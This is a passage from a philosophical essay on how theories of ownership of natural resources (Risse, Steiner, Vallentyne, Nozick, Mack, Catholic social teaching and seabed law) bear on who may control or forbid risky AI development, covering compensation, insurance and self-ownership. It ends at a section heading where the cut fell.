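If natural resources belong to everyone, it would be odd if only the citizens of one country could vote on how a company used them. Texans might welcome a data centre for the jobs and tax revenue, while people in Bangladesh would share the risk and get much less in return. But if everyone alive could vote, foreigners could also decide about Texan hospitals, which use natural resources too, unless a narrower rule prevented it.

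In *The Human Right to Water and Common Ownership of the Earth*, Risse defends a global version of ownership, in which humanity collectively owns the resources and spaces that exist without human accomplishment. He is reviving an idea that Grotius, Hobbes, Pufendorf and Locke debated in the seventeenth century, when European powers were dividing up the planet. He argues that each person therefore has natural rights as a co-owner, and that states have to preserve them.

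Abizadeh explains that Risse rejects joint ownership in favour of what he calls common ownership, which gives each person an equal opportunity to use the earth's resources to satisfy her basic needs, but no right to exclude other co-owners who are doing the same. Risse cites the World Health Organization's estimate that a person needs at least 20 litres of clean water a day. Villagers would have a strong complaint if a data centre took that water from them, but Risse's theory would not entitle them to a say in what the data centre did if everyone still had plenty.

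Risse does use the idea to limit what states may decide alone. In *Humanity's Collective Ownership of the Earth and Immigration*, he argues that a country's immigration policy must meet a global standard by admitting a proportionate number of people. A country that uses too little of its land and resources can be expected to admit more people or give up some of the resources. He also proposes a global compact on water, with a body to monitor how much each region has.

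Climate change is a closer parallel to AI, because emissions in one country endanger people everywhere. Risse (2008), in *Who Should Shoulder the Burden?*, argues that the world should regulate access to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions. He rejects equal shares per person and combines the principles that polluters should pay and that those able to pay should. Even here, he gives no individual co-owner the right to forbid someone else's emissions. His premises might support a treaty regulating dangerous training runs, but they wouldn't require a global vote. They would certainly make it harder for a government to say that the runs on its territory were nobody else's business.

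Critics doubt that what Risse describes is ownership. *On Collective Ownership of the Earth* (2014), part of a symposium on *On Global Justice*, the book in which Risse set out the theory, asks what humanity still owns once a country has property law. If someone owns a house and a backyard under New Jersey law, does humanity own them too? On Risse's view, property law is legitimate only if people can meet their basic needs, but they need not do so by using the earth directly. A country could presumably meet this condition through wages and welfare payments without consulting anyone about data centres. Abizadeh thinks Risse's ownership right is really a moral limit on systems of property.

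Abizadeh also thinks Risse dismisses joint ownership too quickly. Risse imagines the earth's joint owners choosing rules for managing it, each with a veto over the choice, and concludes that they would agree only on a right to meet basic needs. Abizadeh sees no reason why they would leave all the management to states. They might well leave farms and hospitals to governments but decide collectively on projects that could kill everyone. This may be the most attractive form of the veto, since each person would use it only once, in choosing the rules, and couldn't later block every new clinic. But people choosing rules would want protection from such projects even if they didn't think of themselves as owners.

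People who live near a site may have a stronger claim to its resources than everyone else. Angell (2019), in *Resource Rights*, discusses philosophers who hold that people can acquire a special claim to control a resource central to their lives. One example is Mount Arafat, where Muslims pray during the hajj and which no similar mountain could replace. Angell argues that anyone who accepts this must also accept special claims to replaceable resources, such as water. A farming town that depends on a river might then have some claim to control the water a data centre would use, even if the town could use other water instead. On Angell's account, other considerations can override these claims. The town's claim would also concern only the river, so it would not give the town any special authority over risks that the model poses to people thousands of miles away.

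### The law of the deep seabed

International law already treats some natural resources as the property of humanity as a whole. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction and its minerals "the common heritage of mankind". No country may claim the seabed, and a company that wants to mine there needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority, which acts on humanity's behalf. This arrangement is quite close to Grunebaum's version of joint ownership.

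Although humanity is the owner, governments cast the votes. Each member has one vote in the Authority's assembly, so Nauru, a Pacific island country of about 12,000 people, has as many votes as India. No single member can veto mining. Under a 1994 agreement, once a technical commission has recommended a mining plan, the Authority's council approves it unless at least two thirds of the members voting reject it. A company can therefore get permission even if most of the council votes against it.

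The owners also can't always block mining by failing to agree on the rules. In June 2021 Nauru invoked a provision that gave the Authority two years to complete its mining regulations. The members missed the deadline, but under the 1994 agreement the council must still consider applications. In 2024 the president of Palau, Surangel Whipps, called for a moratorium, but Palau can't impose one by itself.

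The Authority can order a company to suspend work that threatens serious harm to the marine environment. But a miner who follows the rules acquires title to the minerals on bringing them up. If a manufacturer later used seabed copper in a data centre, humanity's former ownership of the copper would give it no say over which models ran there. The seabed precedent therefore supports control over extraction much better than control over AI.

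The United States has never ratified the convention, and a 1980 statute lets its government license American companies to mine the same seabed. A country could likewise refuse to join a treaty that required the world's consent for frontier training. Its training would be harder to stop than seabed mining, because the data centre would be on its own territory.

### The universal destination of goods

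Catholic social teaching also holds that the earth is for everyone, but it doesn't begin from self-ownership. In *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on AI, Leo XIV restates the principle of the "universal destination of goods", which holds that God gave soil, water, air and other natural resources to the whole human family, and that everyone has an inherent right to use them, now and in the future. Leo accepts private property but says it is "always subordinate" to this principle. He quotes John Paul II, who called the subordination the "first principle of the whole ethical and social order".

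Locke also began with God's gift of the earth to humanity, so left-libertarians will find the starting point familiar. But Leo regards property as a means of protecting and managing goods so that they serve the common good. On this view, it isn't enough for an owner to pay for whatever exceeds her fair share, because what she does with her property also matters. The doctrine therefore suits dangerous AI better than the equal-share view in at least one way, since a developer might pay the full rent on its land and electricity and still misuse them.

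Leo also applies the principle to things people have made, including patents, algorithms, digital platforms, technological infrastructure and data among the goods intended for everyone. Left-libertarians can't easily extend their view in this way, because an algorithm is not a natural resource. That doesn't affect Leo's argument, which is about what goods are for, not whether anyone made them.

Leo's main worry in this passage is that these goods are concentrated in a few hands and other people can't share in them. Wider sharing would not necessarily make AI safer. If a model could help people build biological weapons, giving everyone access might considerably increase the danger. He also says regulation should ensure respect for the environment and prevent waste and new forms of exploitation, which gives governments a reason to restrict some uses as well as to widen access.

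Leo appeals to subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect. He argues that large technology companies now hold the kind of power over daily life that the principle is supposed to restrain. He wants independent checks, transparency about algorithms, fair access to data and ways for people to seek redress. He also wants governments and transnational institutions to make sure that local communities, universities and other associations have a voice. But he doesn't propose a vote of all humanity or give any of these groups the right to forbid a model.

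In *Pope Leo*, Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema*, reads the encyclical mainly as a call to share the wealth that AI creates. He connects it with "universal basic capital", a policy of giving everyone a stake in productive assets from the start, which would be closer to Steiner's payments than to Infirm's veto. Leo also calls for the "disarmament" of AI, which sounds more like a ban, but Gardels takes Leo to mean that human spiritual needs and the common good should come before the race for efficiency and profit.

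## The view that resources begin unowned and developers owe little or nothing

If the earth began unowned, as right-libertarians think, nobody had the right to stop a developer from using natural resources or to charge it for them. Murray Rothbard and Jan Narveson set no conditions on appropriation. Robert Nozick required that it not leave others worse off, but this condition is easy to meet.

### No owner and no victim

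Cohen asks in *Nozick on Appropriation* why the original privatisation of the earth was not a theft of what people should have held in common. Edward Feser once answered, in a passage quoted in Vallentyne's *On Original Appropriation*, that taking something wrongs you only if you had a right to it, and nobody has a right to an unowned thing (Vallentyne 2007). Narveson, whom Vallentyne also quotes, calls the world "just stuff", which comes with no rules attached. On this reasoning, a company that claimed an empty stretch of desert for a data centre would owe nobody compensation.

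Rothbard put more weight on labour. In *For a New Liberty* he compared the pioneer who clears land to a sculptor who works a lump of clay. Neither created the material, but each turned it into something useful, and Rothbard thought nobody else had a better claim to the result.

Long (2019), in *Getting Self-Ownership in View*, adds that humanity can't plausibly claim land that no human has touched. He asks whether a civilisation in the Andromeda galaxy would own a share of Iowa's cornfields just by existing. Long is one of the market anarchists who also call themselves left-libertarians.

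Vallentyne agrees that natural resources start out unowned. He replies that this only means everyone is free to use them, and that it doesn't establish when one person may end that freedom for everyone else. Suppose I water a wild apple tree and go home, and you come along and pick the apples. If I drive you off by force, I wrong you unless the tree has become mine, and we disagree about whether watering it was enough. A rule that gives me the tree for watering it is a moral rule, and so is one that gives it to me only if I pay for any excess over my fair share, but neither follows from the fact that the tree had no owner.

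This shows that Feser's argument fails as a proof, though Vallentyne admits that it doesn't show the hard-liners are wrong. It also answers much of Long's complaint, because people can owe payment for taking too much even if humanity never owned untouched land.

Gibbard, in a passage quoted in Eric Mack's *The Self-Ownership Proviso* (1995), says that I may use up a resource and so reduce your opportunities, but I need your consent to put you under a new duty, such as a duty to keep off my land. Mack, a right-libertarian, answers that Gibbard's principle is much more plausible for rights against other people than for a mere freedom to use things. Van der Vossen's *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation* also defends the view that an individual can create property rights without anyone's agreement.

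### Value that nobody had noticed

Israel Kirzner, an economist of the Austrian school, argues that people who discover a resource have in effect created it, a claim that Vallentyne's reply does not address. In a passage reprinted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2013), he writes that a newly found island "entered into existence at the moment of its discovery" as far as human decisions and ethical judgements are concerned. *The Entrepreneurial Justice of the Market Process*, Candela's review of Kirzner's book on distributive justice, sets out the "finders-keepers" rule that follows, under which an unowned object belongs to whoever discovers that it is available and potentially valuable, and takes possession of it.

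Kirzner wrote long before large language models, but his argument extends easily to them. Sand was worth very little until people learned to make semiconductors. Oil companies burned off gas at the well because they had no profitable way to sell it, and old forum posts earned almost nothing. Engineers found uses for all three. Bradley, who also works in the Austrian tradition, treats even the supply of minerals as similar to manufacturing, since it depends on human knowledge. If that is right, the public has no claim to the value of AI's raw materials, because they had hardly any value before the industry existed.

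Candela's example is Malcom McLean, the trucker who developed container shipping. The ships, cranes, lorries and containers already existed, and McLean saw how to combine them. An AI company's founders could similarly say that they saw how to combine chips, electricity and text.

Strictly speaking, Kirzner would credit an AI company's founders and not its engineers. In *Producer, Entrepreneur, and the Right to Property*, a paper he presented in 1973, he argues that the entrepreneur is, in the morally relevant sense, the sole producer of the whole product. Workers and landowners supply services and are paid for them. A salaried engineer who merely carried out someone else's plan would therefore have a claim only to her wages.

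Vallentyne concedes that if Kirzner is right, many appropriations need not leave anyone a fair share, because he agrees that creators owe nothing for what they create. He denies that discoverers are usually creators, but doesn't defend the denial in that paper. Elsewhere he argues that nobody made natural resources and that the first claimant was lucky. On luck, Kirzner says that some people are surrounded by more opportunities than others, but they still have to be alert enough to notice them.

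Noticing an opportunity that others missed seems a good reason for the discoverer to do better than someone who walked past it. It is a weaker reason for her to keep everything forever, since somebody else would probably have noticed it later. Nozick makes this point himself in *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974), where a man finds a substance in an out-of-the-way place, discovers that it cures a disease, and takes the whole supply. At first he makes nobody worse off. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that others would have found the substance without him, and Nozick thinks this might justify limiting his rights, such as his right to bequeath it. Nozick suggests time limits on patents for a similar reason. If a rival laboratory would have found the same use for a resource a year later, this reasoning might support giving the discoverer a year's head start.

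The discovery argument also protects fewer people than right-libertarians would like. When AI companies bid up the price of gas, much of the gain may go to a family that inherited a gas field and discovered nothing. The equal-share payment also already lets discoverers keep much of the gain from their discoveries. If only one engineer has seen what a sandpit is good for, rival bidders will offer only the price of ordinary sand, and her rent is based on that price. Her payment rises once others see the same use. Kirzner could fairly object that they may have learned of it from her.

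### Property as part of a person's life

The most ambitious right-libertarian argument is that nobody can consistently accept self-ownership and reject private property. It is meant to answer an egalitarian objection, which Feser (2004) explains in *There Is No Such Thing as an Unjust Initial Acquisition*, that owning my talents and labour does not settle whether I own the materials I used them on.

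Mack (2009), in *Individualism and Libertarian Rights*, starts from the idea that each person may live for her own ends and need not sacrifice herself for others. This freedom would be worth little if others could force the sacrifice on her, so she needs rights against interference. But people also pursue their ends by farming, building and trading, and Mack thinks the reasons for protecting their bodies also apply to what they acquire. A woman who has gathered an acorn shouldn't have to keep it in her "sweaty grasp" to stop others from taking it. He denies that there is any fair share of nature fixed in advance, just as there is no fair share of talent.

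Long reaches a similar conclusion by comparing property to food. Just as the food I eat becomes part of my body, the things I transform become part of my projects, so anyone who seizes them makes me serve her purposes. According to Russell, left-libertarians and the right-libertarians who reject every proviso must both hold that the self ends at the skin, while other libertarians think it extends beyond the skin.

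A developer could use this argument to say that its trained models are extensions of the people who built them. It is harder to say whose extension a data centre is, because thousands of people work on it and most of the shareholders have never seen it. Long doesn't think self-ownership supports existing capitalism, because he blames the concentration of productive property on state interference. He also allows that things can be part of a person to a greater or lesser degree, and that forcing someone to work intrudes on her much more than taking her money does. A left-libertarian could add that a charge on the unimproved value of a gas field intrudes even less.

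Vallentyne denies that ownership follows from labour at all. In *On Mack on Locke on Property*, he imagines secretly trespassing on someone else's land to plant and cultivate it. He owns his labour, but he doesn't come to own the land. Mack can accept this, because his principle covers only materials that nobody else has already made part of her life. But then labour gives the worker a title only if the material was open to her beforehand, and the original dispute is about the terms on which it was open.

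The labour argument has recently appeared in writing about AI. Frazier (2026), a legal scholar at the University of Texas, published *Locke, Meet Claude* in April during a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense. Anthropic had insisted that the government not use its models for domestic mass surveillance or to operate lethal autonomous weapons, and the department had designated the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge stayed the designation, and Frazier thinks Locke helps explain what was wrong with it.

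He argues that as people adapt AI tools to their own values and goals, the tools increasingly become products of their labour, so the government should have to meet a higher bar before it interferes. He holds that the burden of justification falls on the government. This argument protects the user of a personalised assistant more directly than the company that trained the model. It also faces the trespasser problem, since a user who spends months adapting a company's model doesn't obviously come to own any of it.

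Frazier's position is more moderate, however. He quotes Locke's proviso, and Locke's view that whatever a person takes beyond what he can use before it spoils belongs to others. He applies the point about spoilage to training data and criticizes studios that use copyright to keep data from AI developers. Locke's argument favors the developers in that case. But Frazier also worries about single firms that control more and more of the world's scarce computing power. He admits that they will almost certainly use it, so it won't spoil in any ordinary sense, but he asks whether scientists will have enough left for basic research. A Lockean who shares that concern has some reason to limit what the largest developers may buy.

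### Nozick's condition

Nozick accepts a weak form of the Lockean proviso. Under this proviso, no one can acquire a permanent right to an unowned thing if losing the freedom to use it makes others worse off, unless the person acquiring it fully compensates them. Having fewer things left to appropriate doesn't count as a loss. In his example, no one may claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes. The same limit applies if an owner's water hole is the only one left because his neighbours' have dried up through no fault of his.

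Suppose a hundred households draw water from an unowned stream, and free use is worth 10 a year to each. A company claims the stream to cool a data centre, which earns 100,000 a year after other costs and brings each household benefits worth 6. Each household is 4 worse off, so the company owes 400 and keeps 99,600. If the benefits were worth 12, it would owe nothing.

Vallentyne objects that this pays people only their reservation price, the least that would leave them as well off as if the company had never come. The company keeps the rest. If rival firms would have paid 50,000 a year for the stream, a left-libertarian would start from that figure. A right-libertarian may reply that the villagers could never have earned 50,000 from the water themselves. That's true, but the company didn't make the stream either. Widerquist (2024) similarly complains in *The Problem of Property* that Nozick's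 proviso gives workers nothing for their claim to the land, and adds that it ignores significant harms.

Even 400 may be too much on another reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Libertarianism* points out that Nozick sometimes compares the whole system of private property with a system of common use, which is hard to reconcile with a theory about individual acts. By that comparison, the households have no complaint if they live better than they would in a world without private property, as nearly everyone does. Nozick himself says the baseline is so low that the proviso matters only in a catastrophe or a situation like being on a desert island.

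Mack points out that the baseline is also vague. We could compare people's lives with life before the last Ice Age, or with what would happen if we abolished property rights over everything that exists now. The choice would matter a great deal for AI. If we abolished property tomorrow, anyone might copy the best trained models for free, so a company that charges for access would leave people worse off than they would be without property rights. Mack finds such a high baseline suspicious because it gives people a claim on what others have made. If the baseline were life before the last Ice Age, a developer could take a lot before anyone had a complaint.

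Most of the losses people fear from AI would not violate Nozick's proviso. Nozick says that a person can acquire materials and use them to compete with another seller without violating it, so a translator who loses her work to a model has no claim under it. Nor does a company violate it by withholding a model that could cure a disease. Nozick gives the example of a medical researcher who makes a drug from easily available chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. He thinks the researcher deprives nobody, since others can get the same chemicals. A company that bought up nearly all the advanced chips or electricity in a region would be closer to violating the proviso, like the owner of the only water hole in a desert in another of Nozick's examples.

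The proviso is harder to apply to a dangerous model. Nozick thinks every title carries a "historical shadow" of the proviso, so an owner may not later use his property, alone or together with others, in a way that pushes people below the baseline. Machines that took over most of the world's farmland would surely violate this limit. An AI-designed plague probably would not, since Nozick's examples all concern people whom an owner shuts out, so he would have to condemn it on other grounds. Whether a risk of either disaster is enough to violate the proviso is a separate question.

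The proviso also restricts owners while giving other people only limited control over the property. In another of Nozick's examples, the owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked sailor to leave. This restriction doesn't let the sailor decide what the owner plants there.

Some right-libertarians find even this too demanding. In *Down with the Lockean Proviso*, Kinsella (2009) argues against every proviso, including Nozick's, partly because he thinks nobody can compare one person's satisfaction with another's. This objection seems weak against Nozick, who compares each person only with how she herself would otherwise have fared, though an outsider would still have trouble measuring her loss. Kinsella also cites David Schmidtz, who argues that appropriation leaves more for people who come later. Mack agrees that pioneers usually benefit latecomers, citing Hong Kong, which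 was far more hospitable to new arrivals in the late twentieth century than it would have been if nobody had been able to own anything there. Similarly, most people who use a chatbot benefit from data centres they did not have to build.

### Mack's limit on disabling others

Mack thinks right-libertarians need a proviso, but bases his on self-ownership. If I seal you in a plastic capsule while you sleep, I have wronged you even though the plastic is mine and I never touched your body, because you can no longer use your powers on anything. Mack concludes that owners may not use their property in ways that leave others, on balance, with less room to use their powers than they would have if nobody could own anything. Settlers may fence their farms, but they may not build barriers to keep later arrivals from landing.

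In Feser (2010), *Reply to Block on Libertarianism Is Unique*, a mad scientist walking through an unclaimed meadow with a companion puts on a mask and sucks up all the oxygen for a square mile around, leaving the other man about a minute's worth. The scientist says that nobody owned the oxygen and that he has now mixed his labour with it. Feser's earlier article had denied that any acquisition could be unjust, but it had also defended Mack's proviso, so even at his most radical he thought justice could restrict what an owner did with a resource after acquiring it.

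The difference between Mack's proviso and Nozick's could matter for AI. Nozick lets owners compensate people for a loss with other kinds of benefits, so if machines did nearly all the work and everyone received a generous income, nobody would have a complaint. Mack treats the loss of any chance to use one's powers as a wrong in itself, even if the victim's welfare doesn't fall. People with a generous income but nothing left to do might therefore have a claim under his proviso. He also accepts that many owners can violate it together even if none does so alone, much as separate factories can together produce a dangerous level of pollution. He grants that this makes it hard to say who must change their behaviour.

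The proviso would still be hard to violate. Mack says that someone who trains for an academic career and then finds too many applicants for the jobs just has to adapt. He would presumably say the same about the translator, as long as other work was available.

It isn't clear that self-ownership can support even this much. *The self-ownership proviso* (2018), a critique of Mack, Feser and Russell, argues that it can't. Feser has since given up libertarianism, partly because he came to think that self-ownership is too indeterminate to settle such questions. He now holds, on the basis of natural law, that the earth's resources exist to sustain human life and that everyone has a right of access to their use. He doesn't infer that everyone should have an equal share of them, or even own any part. But he thinks property rights can never be so strong that taking a small part of the surplus of the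 wealthy to help people who are starving would be unjust.

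## Whether a risky use exceeds a fair share

On the payment view, people may use natural resources without asking permission. But Vallentyne adds that nobody may "destroy, ruin, or monopolize" more than her fair share, even if she never claims to own anything. This limit is probably the best way to argue that a public with a right to payment also has a say over risk, because a developer that pays the full rent on its land and copper might still be about to ruin everyone else's.

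### Ruining things without owning them

Left-libertarians have usually put conditions only on appropriation, as Steiner and Vallentyne admit they both did before *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* (2009). They imagine someone in a crowded world who claims no property but wrecks natural resources on a huge scale. Under the older rule she does nothing unjust, because she has appropriated nothing. Under their new rule, she may use an unowned resource only if everyone harmed by that use still has at least an equally valuable opportunity to use resources. If she would use too much, she may use the resource only if she makes up for it by leaving others enough of something else.

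If a liability rule makes payment a condition of acting, someone who can't pay may not act. This matters because people tend to think of a liability rule as permission to act first and pay later. Sobel (2012), in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership*, makes a similar point about Nozick, who sometimes lets one person cross another's boundaries without her consent if he leaves her no worse off in her own judgment. Sobel notes that if nobody could afford the compensation this requires, the principle itself forbids the crossing.

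An owner's enforcement rights can also include prior restraint, or stopping a violation before it happens. Vallentyne is reluctant to allow force except to minimise uncompensated harm. That is less of an obstacle here than it was with unpaid rent, because a disaster too big for anyone to pay for would go uncompensated. A left-libertarian could therefore argue that others may stop a developer in advance if it would ruin more than its share and couldn't make up the loss.

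Steiner and Vallentyne don't draw this conclusion. They assume that everyone knows for certain how an action will affect other people, so the wrecker in their paper definitely causes damage, whereas a developer only risks causing it.

On Ruth's island, ten people hold resources worth 1,000, of which Ruth holds 300. She has paid what she owes on her land. She wants to run an experiment that has a 1% chance of destroying the 700 her neighbours hold. If we count only what actually happens, she exceeds her share only when the experiment goes wrong, and by then it is too late to restrain her. If we count everything she could conceivably destroy, then anyone who lights a bonfire exceeds their share, because the fire could spread. The obvious compromise is to count the expected loss, which is 1% of 700, or 7.

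Steiner and Vallentyne give this compromise some support. They care about the value of the opportunities people start with, and they say in a note that it depends on the chances of later good or bad luck, not on how the luck turns out. That suggests Ruth takes something from her neighbours as soon as she begins, even if nothing goes wrong.

But 7 is not very much, and counting expected losses as ordinary use would apparently allow much larger risks. One of the island's boatbuilders has no land, and her fair share is 100. A 10% chance of destroying all 1,000 also comes to 100. She could apparently give up her claim to land and money, impose a 10% risk of ruining everybody instead, and owe nothing for it. It is hard to believe that any left-libertarian would accept this, so the formula for fair shares can't be the only test of whether a risk is acceptable.

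### Charging 7, requiring insurance or forbidding the experiment

Fennell (2007), in *Property and Half-Torts*, complains that property scholars have mostly ignored an idea familiar from accident law, that one can split a wrong into a risk and a harm. The island could charge Ruth 7 for the risk each time she runs the experiment. Or it could charge her only for the harm, so that she owes nothing if the experiment goes well and 700 if it doesn't.

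If Ruth pays 7 in advance, each of the seven neighbours with land gets 1. On a hundred similar islands the charges would come to 700, enough on average to pay for the one disaster expected among them. This works as long as somebody pools the money and the disasters strike separately. Without a pool, if the disaster struck Ruth's island, her neighbours would have 1 each and no land.

The island also has to agree on the probability. If Ruth puts it at 0.1% and her most worried neighbour puts it at 10%, she offers 0.7 and he demands 70. Insurers can work out the chance of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but they have no such record for a frontier model that might kill everyone.

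Even if 1% is right, 7 is probably too low. People pay more than the expected loss to insure their houses, because losing everything at once is worse than losing a little each year. A farmer who would starve without her field is unlikely to accept a 1% chance of losing it in exchange for 1% of its price. Paying each person whatever she would accept causes a different problem. Sobel imagines someone like Howard Hughes, the reclusive billionaire, who has no interest in the products of industry and is so afraid of contamination that no sum would satisfy him. Under that rule, one such neighbour could stop the experiment and even stop Ruth from lighting a stove.

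Charging Ruth afterwards avoids the argument over probabilities, but she can't pay 700. Apart from anything she has built, she has land worth 300, so her neighbours would still be 400 short if she handed over all of it. If she knows this, she has less reason to be careful.

The island could therefore require her to insure against the full 700 before she starts. An insurer on another island might charge 10 to cover the expected loss and its own costs. It would want to inspect the experiment, and its estimate of the risk might be better than Ruth's or her neighbours' because its own money would be at stake. If every insurer refused, Ruth would have to stop, even without a vote to forbid the experiment.

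But the insurer has to survive the disaster. If it kept its wealth on Ruth's island, it would be ruined with everyone else, and in a worldwide disaster it would have nowhere safe to keep that wealth. Since 1957 American law has required the operators of nuclear power plants to carry insurance but has also capped what they must pay after an accident. An insurer could similarly cover an AI system that caused a power cut or an enormous fraud, but probably not one that ruined most of the world's farmland.

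A ban protects the neighbours whether or not anyone can pay, but it can also deprive them of a large benefit. Suppose a successful experiment would produce a better crop worth 300 to them. The expected gain is 297 and the expected loss is 7, so a ban leaves them 290 worse off on average. Someone who cares only about averages would therefore let Ruth go ahead, but others might object that she shouldn't risk her neighbours' whole livelihood on a bet they haven't agreed to. That is a good reason to stop her, but it is a demand for consent, which the payment view was supposed to make unnecessary.

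### When nobody is left to pay

Compensation is least useful when the disaster kills people. Nozick's partial answer, which Sobel discusses, was that people could sell the right to compensation for their own deaths. One of Ruth's neighbours might sell this right to a merchant from another island and spend the money now. If the experiment later killed the neighbour, the merchant would collect from Ruth.

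The scheme works only if the merchant outlives the neighbour and Ruth can still pay. If the experiment might kill everyone, including Ruth and the merchant, the right is worthless and nobody will buy it. The scheme therefore gives people the least for the risks they have most reason to fear.

Paying people in advance for the risk avoids this problem because they can spend the money while they are alive, as miners do with danger money. But miners agree to take the job. Sobel imagines a pollutant that gives each of a billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of death. A few pennies each might satisfy everyone beforehand. On average, though, one of them will die, and if she was in the prime of life, no amount of money would have made that acceptable to her.

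Nozick also thought that if people were free to injure others as long as they compensated them, everyone would live in fear of being next, and that the public had a legitimate interest in preventing this. Many people already fear AI, so they might make the same complaint now, before any disaster. Sobel doubts that libertarians can use this complaint, since people may also fear falling down a well when nobody has a duty to pull them out, and libertarians don't conclude that passers-by who walk on violate their rights.

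Under the payment view, whether the public can stop a dangerous model depends on what the developer must pay for. If the developer must be able to pay for the harm, it can't take even a small risk of killing everyone, but if it only has to pay for the risk, it can go ahead for a modest fee. Steiner and Vallentyne set uncertainty aside, so they don't say which requirement they would choose.

### Strict and loose self-ownership

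People whom a model might kill have a more direct objection than a complaint about their land, because they own themselves. On what Vallentyne and colleagues call the strict reading of self-ownership, a developer wrongs everyone whose body its model might harm, however small the chance.

Railton (2003), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, an essay from the 1980s, argues that theories of natural rights in Locke's tradition are too strict about pollution and may also be too lax about risks that never lead to damage. Sobel illustrates the first problem with an imaginary pollutant from cars, lawnmowers and toaster factories that makes people's skin itch once a year. If everyone has a very powerful right against unwanted specks landing on their skin, most industry has to stop, which few people could accept. If instead only actual contact counts as a violation, then a developer that ran a 10% risk of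 killing me and got lucky has done me no wrong. A theory that forbade such minor pollution but allowed such a serious risk would have its priorities backwards.

One proposed repair comes from the legal scholar Charles Fried, who suggested that each of us might agree to let others impose trivial risks on us if we may do the same to them. According to Sobel, Railton objects that people impose very unequal risks on each other. The exchange between an AI company and a rice farmer in Laos would be very unequal, because the farmer imposes almost no risk on the company.

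Vallentyne and colleagues' own solution is the loose reading, which may allow exceptions for harm that is very unlikely, trivial or unforeseeable, and for acts with enormous benefits. A developer would have to rely on at least one of these exceptions.

It might say that the probability is very small. Whether that is true depends on the figure and the standard. Aircraft designers try to keep catastrophic failures rarer than one in a billion flying hours, and a 1% chance of killing everyone is very large by that standard. The exception for trivial harm covers a data centre's hum or a badly written email, but not a catastrophe.

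The developer could also say that nobody could have foreseen the harm. This is harder to claim for companies that publish documents about the catastrophes they are trying to prevent, though they might reply that nobody foresaw the particular way the harm came about. Sobel doesn't think this exception belongs on the list. He argues that whether a person could have foreseen a harm affects how much we blame her, but if I can see that her action is about to injure me and she can't, I may still defend myself.

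A developer's best argument for taking the risk is that the benefits would be enormous. Vallentyne and colleagues give the example of avoiding a social catastrophe. A cure for most diseases might also count, but a better way of selling shoes would not. The cure is only a possibility, though, so a developer that discounts the danger because it is unlikely should discount the cure in the same way. And if a slower and safer project would find the same cure ten years later, the risky project's only benefit is having it ten years sooner, though that may decide whether someone who is already ill survives.

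Even if an exception applies, it doesn't give the developer permission. Vallentyne and colleagues also leave unclear whether self-ownership rules out risks that are neither very small nor highly likely, such as a 1% chance of killing everyone. Their definition seems to rule out any serious risk that isn't very small, unless another exception applies, but their summary of what self-ownership definitely rules out mentions only harms that are "highly likely".

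Sobel thinks the exceptions fail on their own terms. If a small enough risk violates nobody's rights, then I may play Russian roulette on you without your consent, as long as the gun has enough chambers. The state may also take organs from the losers of a lottery, as long as each person's chance of losing is small enough. Small risks also add up. If ten developers each run an independent 0.5% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 5%, even though each developer may be below the threshold. A one-in-a-billion chance of death means very little to one person, but a developer who imposes it on eight billion people will kill eight of them on average.

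He proposes a sliding scale instead, on which a smaller or less likely harm takes less social good to justify. For example, he suggests that an act that does a certain amount of harm might have to do at least twenty times as much good. If a model has a 1% chance of killing a million people, that is 10,000 deaths on average, so it would have to save about 200,000 lives. This is a much more sensible test than asking whether a risk falls just above or just below some line. But it allows a person's rights to be overridden if others gain enough, and a developer that promised to cure cancer could easily claim to pass.

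Otsuka defends a narrower right in *Libertarianism without Inequality*, one that forbids others to intentionally use a person as a means by making her sacrifice life, limb or labour. Sobel objects that this right doesn't protect you from a neighbour who blows up his own house to rebuild it, knowing that the blast will injure you, because he isn't using you. A developer who loses control of a model isn't using the people it harms either. If Sobel is right, Otsuka may need a resource-based claim more than Vallentyne does.

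### Two equally dangerous laboratories

A large AI project may both use up resources and endanger people, and the two complaints are easy to confuse. Suppose two laboratories are about to train the same model, with the same 1% chance of killing everyone and leaving the land and sea unharmed. One fills a desert valley and uses fifty times its owners' fair share of water, metal and land. The other has found a more efficient method and works in a basement, well within its owners' fair share. Surely both wrong us equally by endangering us. If so, resource use can't be what makes the desert laboratory's experiment wrong.

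Someone could argue that the basement laboratory does exceed its share after all, because Steiner and Vallentyne's rule is about opportunities to use resources, and dead people have none, even if every field and river survives. But any murderer takes away his victim's opportunity to use land, and it would be odd to say that this is what's wrong with murder.

A more modest reply is that one act can be wrong for two reasons. If the desert laboratory refused to pay, the valley's co-owners might be entitled to take it back, which would also stop the experiment. The test doesn't rule that out. But they would have stopped a dangerous experiment only because the laboratory hadn't paid, and the experiment in the basement would continue.

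Otsuka (2006) argues in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian* that a state has legitimate authority only over people who freely consent to it, which makes the basement laboratory even harder to deal with. He thinks anyone who refuses should be able to acquire land within her fair share and govern it herself. If the laboratory's owners did this, no legislature would have authority over them, and nobody could complain that they had taken too much. Their neighbours would have to base their objection on the right not to be killed.

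That right doesn't require any view about who owns the earth. A right-libertarian who thinks the desert laboratory owes nothing for its valley can object to the danger just as strongly as Steiner can. Lercher (2007), in *Are There Any Environmental Rights?*, similarly argues that the moral right against pollution consists partly of a right that others not impose risks on us negligently, recklessly or intentionally. On this account, someone downstream from a chemical plant can complain about the plant's carelessness without claiming to own the river.

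Common ownership adds a ground for complaint when the damage is to things that nobody has appropriated. If Ruth's experiment burns a neighbour's vegetable patch, he can complain as an ordinary owner, and right-libertarians will take his side. If it kills the fish in the open sea, the most radical of them will say that she has wronged nobody, as long as she has violated no one's self-ownership. Steiner and Vallentyne can say that she has wronged people, because the fish belong to everyone. In their terms, people own a thing only if others need their consent to use it, but a thing can also belong to people who have a right only to compensation. So everyone together can claim compensation from Ruth for the fish, but they can't refuse consent whatever she offers to pay, as the neighbour can with his vegetables.

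### From the copper to the model

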